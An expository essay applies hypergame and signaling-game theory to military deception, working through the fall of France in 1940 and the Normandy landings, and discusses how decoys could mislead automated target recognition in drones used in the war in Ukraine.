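# Hypergame and Signaling-Game Models of Military Deception Against Machine Perception

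## Deception, target recognition and games seen differently

Military deception means deliberately misleading an opponent into acting to the deceiver's advantage. Since the 1970s, researchers have modeled it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of this work uses hypergames and signaling games. In a hypergame, each side has its own version of the conflict, which may differ from the other's. In a signaling game, one side chooses what the other observes before the other acts. Both models describe deceiving people, but in the war in Ukraine, software now does some of the observing. It finds vehicles, guns and soldiers in a drone's camera images and sometimes steers the drone into them.

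Whether software can be deceived depends partly on the definition. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, use the philosopher James Mahon's definition, in which deceiving means intentionally giving another person a false belief or keeping a true one from them. Davis (2016), in *Deception in Game Theory*, a US Air Force thesis, defines deception by its result, as misleading others into actions that benefit the deceiver. Davis's definition is easier to apply to a machine, because it covers a drone misled into flying at the wrong object whether or not the drone's software can believe anything.

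### Hiding and showing

Pawlick and colleagues build on a distinction between "hiding the real" and "showing the false", which they credit to the military deception writers Hy Rothstein and Barton Whaley. The British army did both before the second battle of El Alamein, in Egypt in October 1942. Hiding makes a real thing look absent or harmless, and in the north, where the army meant to attack, it put canvas covers over tanks so that they looked like trucks from the air. It showed the false in the south by laying a dummy water pipeline at a pace that suggested a later attack in the wrong place.

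Decoys and feints are both forms of showing. A decoy is a false object meant to pass for a real one, and a feint is a real but limited move that suggests a false intention. Hiding works when the enemy leaves a real target alone, and showing usually works when the enemy spends something on a false one, such as a shell, a drone or a division's attention. For target-recognition software, successful hiding corresponds to a missed target and successful showing to a false alarm.

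### How a recognizer works

A recognizer is software that detects and classifies targets in sensor data. The military calls this automated target recognition (ATR). *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), by KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics, lists detection, classification and tracking as the three functions of an ATR module.

A recognition system's input is always numbers. An ordinary camera delivers a grid of brightness values, and a thermal camera delivers a grid of infrared intensities. A radar delivers the strength and delay of echoes, which a processor can turn into a profile or picture of the object. In current systems, a neural network then multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers. Roughly speaking, early layers detect edges and patches of contrast, and later ones detect combinations of them, such as a row of wheels or a gun barrel.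 The network outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program drops every box that scores below a threshold chosen by its developers, removes duplicates, and passes the rest to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. YOLOv8, a free program whose name stands for "You Only Look Once", detects and labels objects in a single pass. According to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on open-source software of this sort.

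Developers train the network on images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and named them, rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like. They run the network on these images and adjust its internal weights slightly after each error, until the output matches the human labels well enough. The confidence score therefore measures how strongly an object resembles the labeled examples, not the probability that it is a working tank.

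Target recognition software is limited by the quality of its training examples. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's huge stock of drone video comes mostly from cheap analog cameras. She said software trained on it can tell a tank from a vehicle or a human, "but not more than that", and cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. That much footage should help the software cope with smoke, mud and bad lenses, but it will help with decoys only if someone has spotted and labeled the decoys in it.

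The other limit is the list of classes, which developers fix before training. Many classifiers convert their raw scores into shares that add up to one, so one class usually ranks highest even when the object belongs to none of them. YOLOv8 scores each class separately, so all the scores can be low, in which case the program treats the object as background. If the list contains "launcher" but not "dummy launcher", neither method can give the correct answer for a plywood launcher, which may be labeled a launcher or not detected at all. Engineers call an object out of distribution when it is unlike the training examples, but a good decoy may not fit that description because its builders made it to resemble them.

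### Where people still decide

Most fielded drones use only part of this machinery. The common form is last-mile targeting, in which a pilot selects an object on the video and the software keeps the drone on course for it after jamming has cut the radio link. The Kyiv Independent compared this to the focus tracking in a decent camera. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 report for the Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank, Stepanenko (2025) judged that neither army was using AI drones at scale and that drones with machine vision still depended on people to tell targets apart.

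The reports from 2026 describe wider use of AI but much the same division of labor between people and machines. In March, KSE Institute still called AI mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes or approves the decisive step. In May, *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reported that machine vision was used in the last several hundred meters before impact. In August, large-scale use was still limited to locking onto a target that an operator had already chosen, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of New York Times reporting.

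Even this limited help matters a great deal to the pilots. The Decoder cites a CSIS estimate that autonomous guidance in the final approach raises the hit rate of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells guidance modules for about 70 dollars each, gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure for one brigade, an increase from 20 to 80 percent. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but it agrees with the CSIS estimate. Neither figure measures whether the object was worth hitting. The guidance works as intended even when it keeps the drone locked on a plywood gun that the pilot selected.

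The lock can also fail by itself. Stepanenko describes footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armored vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them going after camouflaged targets. Armies choose which videos to publish, so the absence of such footage is weak evidence that camouflage defeated the software. Meanwhile, fiber-optic cables have spread as a simpler answer to jamming. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that drones trailing a cable made up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. A cable gives the enemy no signal to jam, and the pilot can keep watching until impact.

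A smaller group of drones reportedly selects targets without an operator approving the strike. Stepanenko cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert on one such Russian drone, seen in May 2025, which Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 times a day in test groups of two to six. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports Ukrainian investigators' reconstruction, in which operators set the gas station as the destination and software trained to recognize propane tanks chose the final aiming point. The drone failed to get around a building and never reached the tanks. As evidence for this account, Meduza reports that the drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, that none of the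 group of about six was transmitting, and that the code on one unencrypted module showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. This evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters photographed the modules in two other wrecks, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

Ukraine is testing software in occupied Crimea that selects targets by itself, according to Meduza. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone used by Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, which matches what it sees against a database of targets and can work with or without a pilot. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone also picked and struck a target by itself, though within an area that people had mapped.

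So people are still involved even here, since they choose the gas station, draw the map and write the list of classes. But what a decoy has to do depends on when they stop looking. In last-mile targeting, it has to fool the pilot first, and the software then repeats the pilot's mistake. By the investigators' account of the Zaporizhzhia drone, a decoy tank would have had to get past only the recognizer.

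### Games in which everybody knows the rules

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Formally, a combination a is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative action bᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's payoff, aᵢ is player i's action in a, and a₋ᵢ is the other players' actions.

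Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in single actions, because the loser of a round would rather have played something else, and after a tie both players would. It does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. In that equilibrium, each player chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

All this assumes that the players know the game. Bayesian games, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in the late 1960s, relax this assumption. Each player has a type that the others cannot see, such as strong or weak. All players know the possible types and start with a probability for each, called a prior. A general who knows that the regiment across the river is either real or fake, but cannot tell which, may put the chance that it is real at 30 percent and plan for both cases.

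Davis's claim that games of this sort do not cover players who are "absolutely convinced" of something false is a little too strong, because an analyst can write such a conviction into a Bayesian game by giving the truth a prior of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the new evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero and no observation can change the player's mind. But if something happens that the player held to be impossible, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no guidance. A zero prior also doesn't describe a player who has never thought of a possibility, because that possibility is missing from the player's list.

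### Hypergames

For players in this condition the operational researcher Peter Bennett proposed hypergames in 1977, and he and Malcolm Dando soon applied the idea to the fall of France in 1940. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define a hypergame as H = (N, {G₁, …, Gₙ}), where N is the set of players and Gᵢ is the perceptual game of player i, the game as that player believes it to be. Each perceptual game has three parts, Gᵢ = (Nᵢ, Aᵢ, Rᵢ):

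- Nᵢ is the set of players that i believes are taking part.
- Aᵢ contains every combination of the actions that i believes the players have. The part Aᵢⱼ holds the actions that i credits to player j.
- Rᵢ contains the preferences as i sees them. The part Rᵢⱼ is i's idea of how j ranks the outcomes.

Rankings replace numerical payoffs because analysts can often tell that a government would rather lose a province than its capital, but can rarely measure how strong that preference is.

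Any of the three parts can be wrong. Trencsenyi and colleagues call a perception underperceived if it omits something that is there, and overperceived if it includes something that is not there. Successful hiding causes the first error, and a successful decoy causes the second.

The levels of a hypergame, which Wang and colleagues formalized in 1988, depend on who knows that the players see different games. At level 0 all players see the same game, so the model is an ordinary game. At level 1 the perceptual games differ and nobody is aware of it, so H¹ = {G₁, …, Gₙ} describes the whole situation. At level 2 at least one player knows that the views differ. Each player's view is then itself a hypergame, made up of the games Gᵢⱼ that player i believes each player j to be playing. A deceiver who knows what the victim believes is at level 2 even if the victim suspects nothing.

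Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate misperception with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the second player does not know that scissors exists. The table gives the first player's payoff in the full game; the second player's payoff is its negative.

| | Second plays rock | Second plays paper | Second plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| First plays paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
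| First plays scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The second player's perceptual game is this table without its last row and last column. (The survey ranks ties above wins for this player, which looks like a slip, and the ordinary rules suit the example better.) With only rock and paper available, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so it is the better choice whatever the opponent does. The second player will play paper every time and expect the first player to do the same.

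The outcome depends on the level of the hypergame. If neither player knows that they see the game differently, the first player assumes that the opponent has all three actions and mixes them equally. Because the second player always plays paper, the first player wins a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third, for an average of zero. The second player's ignorance has not yet hurt their average result. At level 2, the first player knows that the opponent has never heard of scissors, so they predict paper, play scissors and win at once. The second player's misperception is the same in both cases, but the first player benefits only when they know about it. In either case, the second player eventually meets a move they did not know existed, which Bennett called strategic surprise.

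Wang and colleagues also extended Nash equilibrium to hypergames. At level 1, a combination of strategies is a hypergame Nash equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every player's own perceptual game. At level 2, it must be one in every game Gᵢⱼ that any player attributes to anyone. This condition is demanding, and no combination of strategies in the scissors example meets it. The only equilibrium in the second player's game is paper against paper, while the only one in the first player's game is the equal mixture, which uses an action that the second player's game does not contain.

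The condition is easier to meet when the overlooked option would not have been worth using anyway. For example, a garrison guards the only road it knows into a valley. The besiegers know of a second track, but it is too steep for their guns, so they stay in camp. If guarding the road has no downside for the garrison, guarding it and staying in camp are best replies to each other on either side's map. Each day goes as the garrison expects, even though its map is wrong.

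Both examples fit the broader term "misperceived equilibrium", in which each side responds optimally to its own view of the game and at least one view is wrong. In the garrison example, this can last for years. In the level-1 round of rock-paper-scissors, the first player shows scissors in one round out of three, so on average the second player's view lasts only until the third round.

### Signaling games

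A signaling game is a Bayesian game with a fixed order of moves. Davis writes it as a set of types T, a set of messages M, a set of actions A, and payoffs for a sender and a receiver. Chance first draws the sender's type according to probabilities that both players know. The sender sees the type and chooses a message, or signal, which need not be true. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, forms a belief about the type, and acts. The payoffs depend on the type, the signal and the action.

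Suppose the sender owns a position that holds either a real gun or a dummy, and the signal is how the position looks from above. The receiver decides whether to fire. Say one position in four holds a real gun. If real and dummy positions look alike, the signal carries no information, and the receiver's belief that the gun is real stays at 25 percent. Game theorists call this pooling. If only the real guns have tire tracks leading up to them, the belief rises to 100 percent where there are tracks and falls to zero where there are none, which is called separating. There are also cases in between. If every real gun has tracks and the sender has faked tracks at half of the dummies, Bayes' rule puts the chance that a position with tracks is real at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40 percent.

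These patterns are equilibria only if neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The standard concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, also requires the receiver's beliefs to follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. A sender who gains whenever the enemy fires at dummies has reason to fake the tracks if faking is cheap, which makes full separation hard to sustain. Later models add a detector that warns the receiver of deception with known error rates.

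Pawlick and colleagues point out that in some of these equilibria the sender can lead the receiver to a specific false belief. Even then, the receiver in a signaling game has always allowed for deception. In the gun example, the receiver may well shell a dummy, but knows the proportion of dummies and roughly how often the enemy fakes the tracks. If the enemy builds more dummies and the receiver learns of it, the prior probability that a gun is real falls, and at some point firing stops being worthwhile.

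A player in a level-1 hypergame does not consider that a target might be a dummy. A gunner who has never heard of dummies puts the chance that a gun-shaped object is a gun at 100 percent, so he fires more shells as dummies are added, until someone inspects a wreck and finds plywood. A recognizer with no class for dummies keeps classifying them as guns until someone retrains or overrules it, even if its operators have known about the dummies for months.

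## The fall of France, 1940

In the spring of 1940, French commanders prepared for a German attack in one of two places. One was the border with Germany in the south, guarded by a belt of forts called the Maginot Line. The other was the plains of Belgium in the north, which the German army had crossed in 1914. The French thought the Ardennes, the wooded hills between the two, were unsuitable for a major attack and guarded them with weaker forces. When Germany attacked on May 10, the strongest French and British divisions moved into Belgium to meet the attack, while most of the German tanks came through the Ardennes. The tanks crossed the River Meuse three days later, which triggered the collapse of the Allied forces, according to Cranfield University's *The Art of Organisational Resilience*. France signed an armistice on June 22.

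The fall of France was the first real conflict that anyone analyzed as a hypergame. Bennett and Dando published their study in 1979, two years after Bennett's article *Toward a Theory of Hypergames*. They argued that the French plan was sound by the standards of game theory, because it covered every attack that France believed possible. Brumley's *HYPANT* (2003), a Monash University thesis about a computer program for solving hypergames, reports this argument and works through a later version of the model.

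### The French game and the German game

*A Temporal Framework for Hypergame Analysis of Cyber Physical Systems* (Kovach, 2016) reproduces Bennett and Dando's payoffs. In the French game, Germany can attack the Maginot Line or attack in the north, and France can use its mobile troops to reinforce the line or send them north. The German game adds two options, a German attack through the Ardennes and a strong French defense of the center. The table shows the German game, with Germany's payoff first in each cell and France's second. Higher numbers are better, but they only rank the outcomes.

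| | France reinforces the line | France moves north | France defends the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks in the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

The French game consists of the four cells at the top left. In these cells, Germany does better by attacking in the north whatever France does, since it gets 4 instead of 1 or 3 instead of 2. Against that attack, France gets 2 by moving north and 1 by reinforcing the line. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore that Germany attacks in the north and France moves its army north. France expected this outcome, although it ranked it third of the four.

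The full table also has one equilibrium in single actions, in which Germany attacks in the north and France defends the center. If the German planners had believed that France saw the full table, they would have expected a strong defense in the center. Against that defense, the northern attack is worth 3 to them and the Ardennes attack 2, so they would have attacked in the north and met the French army there, as France expected.

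The Ardennes attack makes sense for Germany only if it knows what France has left out of its game, so the model must be a level-2 hypergame. The German planners could work out from the French game that France would move north. Against that move, the Ardennes attack is worth 5 to Germany, and the outcome is the best in the table for Germany and the worst for France. As in the game with the missing scissors, the mistake harmed the player who made it only because the opponent knew about it.

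### Testing an outcome for stability

A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by moving while the others stay put. In 1984, Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel published a method called conflict analysis, which also considers how the opponent would respond. They call a move a unilateral improvement if it takes the player to an outcome it prefers. An outcome is stable for a player who has no such move. It is also stable if the opponent can answer every such move with an improvement of its own that leaves the first player worse off than at the start. An outcome that is stable for all players is an equilibrium.

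Brumley's program applies this test to Fraser and Hipel's version of the fall of France, in which France has only two options even in the German game. The next table gives each side's ranking of the outcomes, with 1 as the best.

| Outcome | French game: France | French game: Germany | German game: France | German game: Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France holds the line, Germany attacks the line | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
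| France moves north, Germany attacks in the north | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| France moves north, Germany attacks the line | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| France holds the line, Germany attacks in the north | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| France holds the line, Germany attacks through the Ardennes | – | – | 4 | 3 |
| France moves north, Germany attacks through the Ardennes | – | – | 5 | 1 |

The test works as follows for the historical outcome, in the last row, with the rankings of the German game:

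1. Germany has its best outcome, so it has no reason to move.
2. France can improve by going back to the line, which takes it from its fifth choice to its fourth.
3. Germany can then switch its attack to the north. This takes Germany from its third choice to its second, so France has to take the threat seriously.
4. France would end up with its sixth choice, which is worse than where it started. The German reply deters France from moving, and the outcome is stable for both sides.

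The outcome France expected, a northern attack against a northern defense, fails the same test. Germany can switch to the Ardennes and go from its fourth choice to its first. If France responds by returning to the line, Germany still gets its third choice, so the threat of that response doesn't deter it from switching. In the French game, the same outcome passes because neither side can do better by changing its own move.

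The program finds two equilibria in the German game. One is the historical outcome, and in the other France holds the line while Germany attacks through the Ardennes. Only the historical outcome is consistent with the French game, whose sole equilibrium has France moving north.

The historical outcome passes the test only with Fraser and Hipel's rankings. In Bennett and Dando's payoffs, France gets 0 from that outcome but could get 2 by reinforcing the line. France would still get 1 if Germany then switched to the north, so the threat of that switch does not deter France from reinforcing. The results differ because Bennett and Dando rank marching north while the Germans come through the Ardennes as France's worst outcome, whereas Fraser and Hipel rank staying behind the forts while the Germans cross Belgium as worse.

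In Bennett and Dando's version, the historical outcome doesn't have to be stable. France acts on its own game, Germany replies to the action it predicts, and France understands what has happened only when it is too late to move. This is also closer to the history. The French went north because they did not expect a major attack through the Ardennes, not because they feared how Germany would answer a return to the line.

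### Surprise and missing outcomes

Bennett uses "strategic surprise" to mean an outcome that does not appear in the victim's game at all. A commander who gives an attack a 5 percent chance and then suffers it, by contrast, has been unlucky but may have planned correctly. The French game had no cell in which the French army moved north while the Germans came through the Ardennes, so the French plan contained no estimate of how likely this was or how much damage it would do.

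Better estimates of the two attacks France did consider would not have helped. Let p be the probability of an attack in the north and 1 − p that of an attack on the line. If the ranks are treated as amounts, which is cruder than the model intends, the French plans are worth:

- moving north: 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p
- reinforcing the line: p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Moving north is better whenever p is above one half. Germany did not plan to make its main attack on the forts, and it did send a large force into Belgium and the Netherlands. Accurate intelligence about these two possibilities would have raised p and strengthened the case for moving north, the plan that failed.

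In the full table, defending the center and moving north are worth the same to France against the two attacks it expected. Against the Ardennes attack, defending the center is worth 3 and moving north is worth 0. If France had listed that attack and the defense against it, even a 1 percent chance of the attack would have made defending the center the better choice. The table overstates the value of that defense, because divisions kept in the center cannot also fight in Belgium and the payoffs do not account for their absence. Still, the example shows that leaving an option off the list can change which choice looks best.

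Better estimates can help when a player's error concerns something its game already includes. Kovach describes another of Bennett and Dando's models, in which two peaceful nations start an arms race. Each ranks joint disarmament highest (4), followed by an arms lead for itself (3), an arms race (2) and a lead for the other side (1). But each believes that the other most wants the lead, so both arm. Both nations' games include all four outcomes, and each nation is wrong only about the other's preferences. Good intelligence could persuade a nation that the other was more likely than not to disarm, and by the same crude arithmetic it would then disarm too.

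An option missing from an opponent's model of the game can also look like one the opponent has listed until the last moment. *Nationalization of the Suez Canal* (Shupe, Wright and colleagues, 1980) analyzes Egypt's 1956 seizure of the canal as a strategic surprise. In Kovach's summary, the model starts in February 1956, when Egypt was negotiating with Britain and the United States over a loan for the Aswan High Dam. The Western game includes the possibility that Egypt will ask Russia for the money instead. Egypt's game has one more option: ask Russia and, if that fails, nationalize the canal. Until Russia declined, both courses would have looked the same to Britain and the United States.

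The stability test gives three equilibria in the Western game. In one, Egypt accepts the loan on its original terms. In the other two, it turns to Russia, with the Western offer either still open or withdrawn. Adding Egypt's secret option keeps the first equilibrium but replaces the other two with nationalization. The West withdrew its offer, Russia made none, and Egypt nationalized the canal in July.

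### Knowing how the story ends

A common objection to these models is that analysts already know the result when they choose the options and preferences. With enough freedom to adjust both, an analyst can probably make any outcome look like the result of sensible choices by two parties who saw things differently. The fall of France supports this objection. The two versions of the model assign France different preferences and different numbers of options, yet both lead to the historical outcome, and a single campaign is not enough to determine which is right.

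Hindsight also affects the evidence about what each side believed. *Trying Not to Lose It*, an article on the campaign, describes the French commander Maurice Gamelin's three-volume *Servir*, which contains his postwar analysis of his own decisions. A general explaining a catastrophe has reasons to say that nobody could have foreseen it. The volumes also include orders, instructions and letters from the time, which are a better basis for reconstructing the game as the French saw it.

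An ordinary game model of a past battle can also fit the known record and then stop fitting when archives open. O. G. Haywood's *Military Decision and Game Theory*, a much-cited paper, applied game theory to decisions from World War II. Some 30 years later, *Military decision, game theory and intelligence* (1990) reported that facts revealed long after Haywood's paper was published affected its core.

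A reader named Laing published comments on Bennett and Dando's model within the year, and they replied in *The Ardennes Revisited* (1979). One defense of such studies is that they are meant to explain past events. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont argue in *Hypergame Theory* (2015) that an analysis of a past conflict can show that each side chose rationally in the game it perceived, and so explain results that neither expected. The French case supports this modest claim. The model shows that one missing option is enough to turn a reasonable plan into a disaster, even if no one was stupid or cowardly, but it does not show that nothing else went wrong in 1940.

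The other defense is to build a model before the outcome is known. In *Shipping in crisis*, Bennett, Huxham and Dando (1981) acknowledged that all earlier applications had analyzed past events, and described a trial on a crisis then under way in the shipping industry, with some involvement from one of the parties. The trial answers the complaint about hindsight, but one case is little evidence of how well hypergames forecast. As late as 2016, Kovach wrote that his own extension of the theory had not been used "in any real capacity" and asked whether analysts could realistically obtain the information it needs.

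Hypergames are much easier to use for the side that knows what its opponent has missed than for the victim of a strategic surprise. A French analyst in 1939 could have modeled the game as Germany saw it only by treating an Ardennes attack as a serious option, and doing so would already have partly prevented the surprise.

### Can a Bayesian game do the same work?

Some theorists doubt that hypergames are needed. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, had already shown how to turn uncertainty about a game's rules into uncertainty about the other players' types. Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, use his approach to rewrite any level-1 hypergame as a Bayesian game. Their procedure has three steps when applied to Bennett and Dando's payoffs.

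First, both players' games receive the same list of actions. The French game gains the Ardennes attack and the defense of the center.

Second, the new cells receive payoffs. In the French game, attacking through the Ardennes gives Germany minus infinity, so France is sure that Germany will never do it. If Germany does it anyway, France receives some constant c. Defending the center also gives France minus infinity. The cells of the original French game keep their payoffs.

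Third, each view becomes a type. France and Germany each have one type that believes in the French game and another that believes in the German game. Each type is certain that the opponent is of the matching type. In reality, a France that believes in the French game meets a Germany that believes in the German game, which both consider impossible. But the German planners of 1940 knew what France had left out. An analyst can include their knowledge by making this German type certain that it faces a France that believes in the French game.

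Sasaki and Kijima prove that if each player in a hypergame chooses an action that belongs to some Nash equilibrium of its own game, then the rewritten game has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which the players' actual types choose the same actions. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs. The converse of their result is also true. In the rewritten game, France still moves north, because an option worth minus infinity to Germany does not change what France expects Germany to do.

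They also consider outcomes in which each player's action is a best reply, by its own payoffs, to what the other player actually does. The rewriting preserves every such outcome but can add new ones, as it does in the French case. The original French game has no payoff for moving north against an Ardennes attack, so it can't be used to determine whether moving north was France's best reply. In the rewritten game, moving north counts as a best reply only because France receives c, a number the procedure made up, both for moving north and for reinforcing the line.

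The rewriting also blurs the difference between dismissing an option and never having thought of it. *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* distinguishes games with such unawareness from Harsanyi's games with incomplete information. Like a prior of zero, a payoff of minus infinity describes only a player who knows about the option. Sasaki and Kijima admit that this matters once the option has been used, because a player who had never thought of it must form a new view of the game, which may be very different from the rewritten one. They add that the hypergame itself doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of player.

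The French belong mostly to the first kind. They could see the Ardennes on any map, but Brumley writes that they disregarded the threat because they believed an attack through it was infeasible. The best-known example of a hypergame is therefore one of the cases that the rewriting distorts least. The distortion would be greater if the victim had never heard of the weapon or the trick.

Rewriting the game also has more technical drawbacks. It requires a planned action for every type, including types that no actual player has. No existing equilibrium concept for Bayesian games corresponds to an outcome that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's own game. Sasaki and Kijima had used such outcomes in *Preservation of Misperceptions* to study misperceptions that survive repeated play.

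Kovach objects more strongly that the rewriting is incomplete, because a Bayesian game needs probabilities that a hypergame does not contain. The objection seems weaker than he suggests, since the procedure itself sets every probability to zero or one. Brumley reports Bennett's own complaint that real players do not use probabilities to work out their opponents' preferences. That is a fair point about how generals think, but it does not affect the proof that the two models predict the same actions.

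So the claim that hypergames reduce to Bayesian games is right about the players' initial actions, for the equilibrium that Sasaki and Kijima studied. It is less convincing after the surprise, when Germany has done something to which France gave zero probability. Bayes' rule does not determine what France should believe next. A hypergame doesn't either, but it at least shows which part of France's view of the game has to be replaced.

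Kovach and colleagues treat human, mechanical and artificial players as interchangeable in hypergame models, and a recognizer with a class missing from its list resembles the French staff, whose view of the game left out the Ardennes. More training images of the listed classes help the recognizer choose more accurately among them, but they do not add the missing class.

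## The Normandy landings, 1944

The German staff of 1944 expected an invasion from England and had considered both of the likeliest landing places, Normandy and the coast around Calais, whereas the French staff of 1940 had left the decisive attack off its list of possibilities. Calais was the natural choice because it offered the shortest crossing, the best air cover and good roads inland. Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, wrote in a report reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum that the Allies expected the Germans to see Calais as the obvious operation. The Allies chose Normandy and tried to keep German attention on Calais with a deception plan, Operation Fortitude.

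*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) describes how the Allies invented a US 1st Army Group under General George Patton and gave it inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. Radio operators sent coded traffic for the Germans to intercept, real troops held maneuvers nearby, and known German agents received false information. A slide version of the paper adds dummy paratroopers that gave off smoke and played recorded gunfire. Even after the landing began on June 6, the Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy.

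The German high command took the landing for a diversion from a larger one still to come, and 19 divisions stayed at Calais. *Second World War Deception*, an Air University paper, quotes the German fighter commander Adolf Galland as saying that the same belief delayed the transfer of fighters to France. Davis writes that the German 15th Army held back for several weeks, while Hendricks and McAfee write of "several critical days". How much this contributed to the Allied victory is debatable, since the decision to sail despite bad weather may have mattered more.

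Game theorists can explain the German mistake in at least four ways: the Germans assigned the wrong probabilities, they reasoned too few steps about an enemy's message, their observations of the Allied forces were too noisy, or they thought they were playing a different game from the Allies.

### What a false belief is worth

In 1982 Irwin Greenberg modeled deception as a change in the victim's probabilities, using a simplified version of the Normandy landings as his example. The victim must choose an action without knowing which state the opponent has chosen. The opponent's deception makes some states look more likely than they are, and its value depends on the payoffs and on these distorted probabilities.

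*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2001; published as a journal article in 2003) gives a payoff table for the Normandy landings. Each cell lists the Allies' payoff first, then Germany's, which is its negative.

| | Germany defends Normandy | Germany defends Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a, −a | 0, 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

The number a is greater than 1 because an unexpected attack at Calais would have been easier than one in Normandy. Crawford sets a at 1.4 in his examples.

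Let q be the probability that the Germans give to an attack on Calais. Defending Normandy then costs them a·q on average, and defending Calais costs them 1 − q. They will defend Calais if q is above 1/(1 + a), which is about 42 percent when a is 1.4. Now let d(q) be the defense they choose at belief q, and let L(d) be what that defense costs them when the landing comes in Normandy. If they would have believed q₀ without the deception and believe q₁ with it, the deception is worth

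L(d(q₁)) − L(d(q₀)).

In this table, a deception that favors Calais is worth either 1 or 0. Raising q from 40 to 45 percent is worth 1 because it moves the defense to Calais, while raising it from 60 to 80 percent is worth 0 because the Germans would have defended Calais anyway. Real armies can be divided, so the jump would be less abrupt in practice. Still, if the Germans already favored Calais, Fortitude was valuable only if q would otherwise have dropped below the threshold, for instance when reconnaissance aircraft found the real fleet. Many deception plans aim to preserve a belief in this way. *Second World War Deception* recommends building the false story on what the enemy already believes.

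The value of a deception depends on what the victim would have believed without it, which nobody can observe. Davis describes a measure that avoids this problem by subtracting the expected value of the game at its true equilibrium from the payoff of the deception. In the equilibrium of the table, the Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + a) and the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability. The Allies' expected payoff is then a/(1 + a), or about 0.58. A successful Fortitude gives them 1, a gain of about 0.42.

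Davis also notes that the literature he surveyed left out the risk of exposure. In the table, the Allies get 0 instead of 0.58 if the Germans see through the plan and defend Normandy. Committing to Normandy is therefore better than the equilibrium mixture only if the Germans are more than 58 percent likely to defend Calais.

Neither calculation explains why the Germans believed what the Allies showed them. The model has the deceiver change q but omits the victim's reasons for letting it change.

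### Why believe an enemy's message?

Crawford treats the phantom army as a message, either "Calais" or "Normandy", that takes almost no resources to send. The Allies send it before both sides choose where to fight. If each side knows that the other is fully rational, the message makes no difference.

To see why, suppose that landings came at Calais six times out of ten after the message "Calais". The Germans would respond to the message by defending Calais. The Allies would then get 1 from landing in Normandy and nothing from landing at Calais, so they would stop landing at Calais after sending that message, and the six-in-ten rate would no longer hold. If the Germans then learned to take "Calais" as a sign of a Normandy landing, the Allies would have reason to change again. In equilibrium, an attack on Calais is equally likely after either message, so the Germans ignore the message and both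 sides randomize as they would without one. The Germans may still guess wrong, but the message does not make that more likely.

Crawford changes this result by assuming that some players on both sides reason only a few steps ahead. There are two kinds of naive attacker:

- Truth-tellers announce Calais and attack Calais.
- Liars announce Normandy and attack Calais.

There are also two kinds of naive defender:

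- Believers defend the place that the message names.
- Inverters defend the other place.

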